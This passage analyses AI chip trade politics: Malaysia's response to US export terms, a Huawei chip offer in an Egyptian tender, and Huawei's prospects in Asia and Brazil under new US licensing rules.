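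Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that Malaysia would not accept American terms that prevented Chinese companies from investing and making chips in the country, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). But he also promised to enforce export laws to protect Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States, worth 233 billion ringgit. That trade is worth more than 100 times the budget of the national AI project, so even a small risk of American retaliation could outweigh the benefits of buying from Huawei. In their reported remarks, neither minister mentioned the Huawei proposal.

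No winner had yet been reported in the Egyptian tender for which Huawei had offered 2,008 chips, even though the government had announced a large Nvidia project in September.

Huawei had until the end of December to meet its own target for launching the 950PR and 950DT in South Korea. The new licence requirement would make it harder for local companies in Thailand and Brazil to buy Nvidia chips, which could help Huawei. It had offered 910Bs in Thailand in 2025, and Huawei Cloud was considering Ascends in the region where Brazil is the largest economy. But the rule was also likely to increase demand in China, and Xu had said Chinese customers would come first, so Huawei could have fewer chips to sell abroad even if more foreign buyers wanted them.
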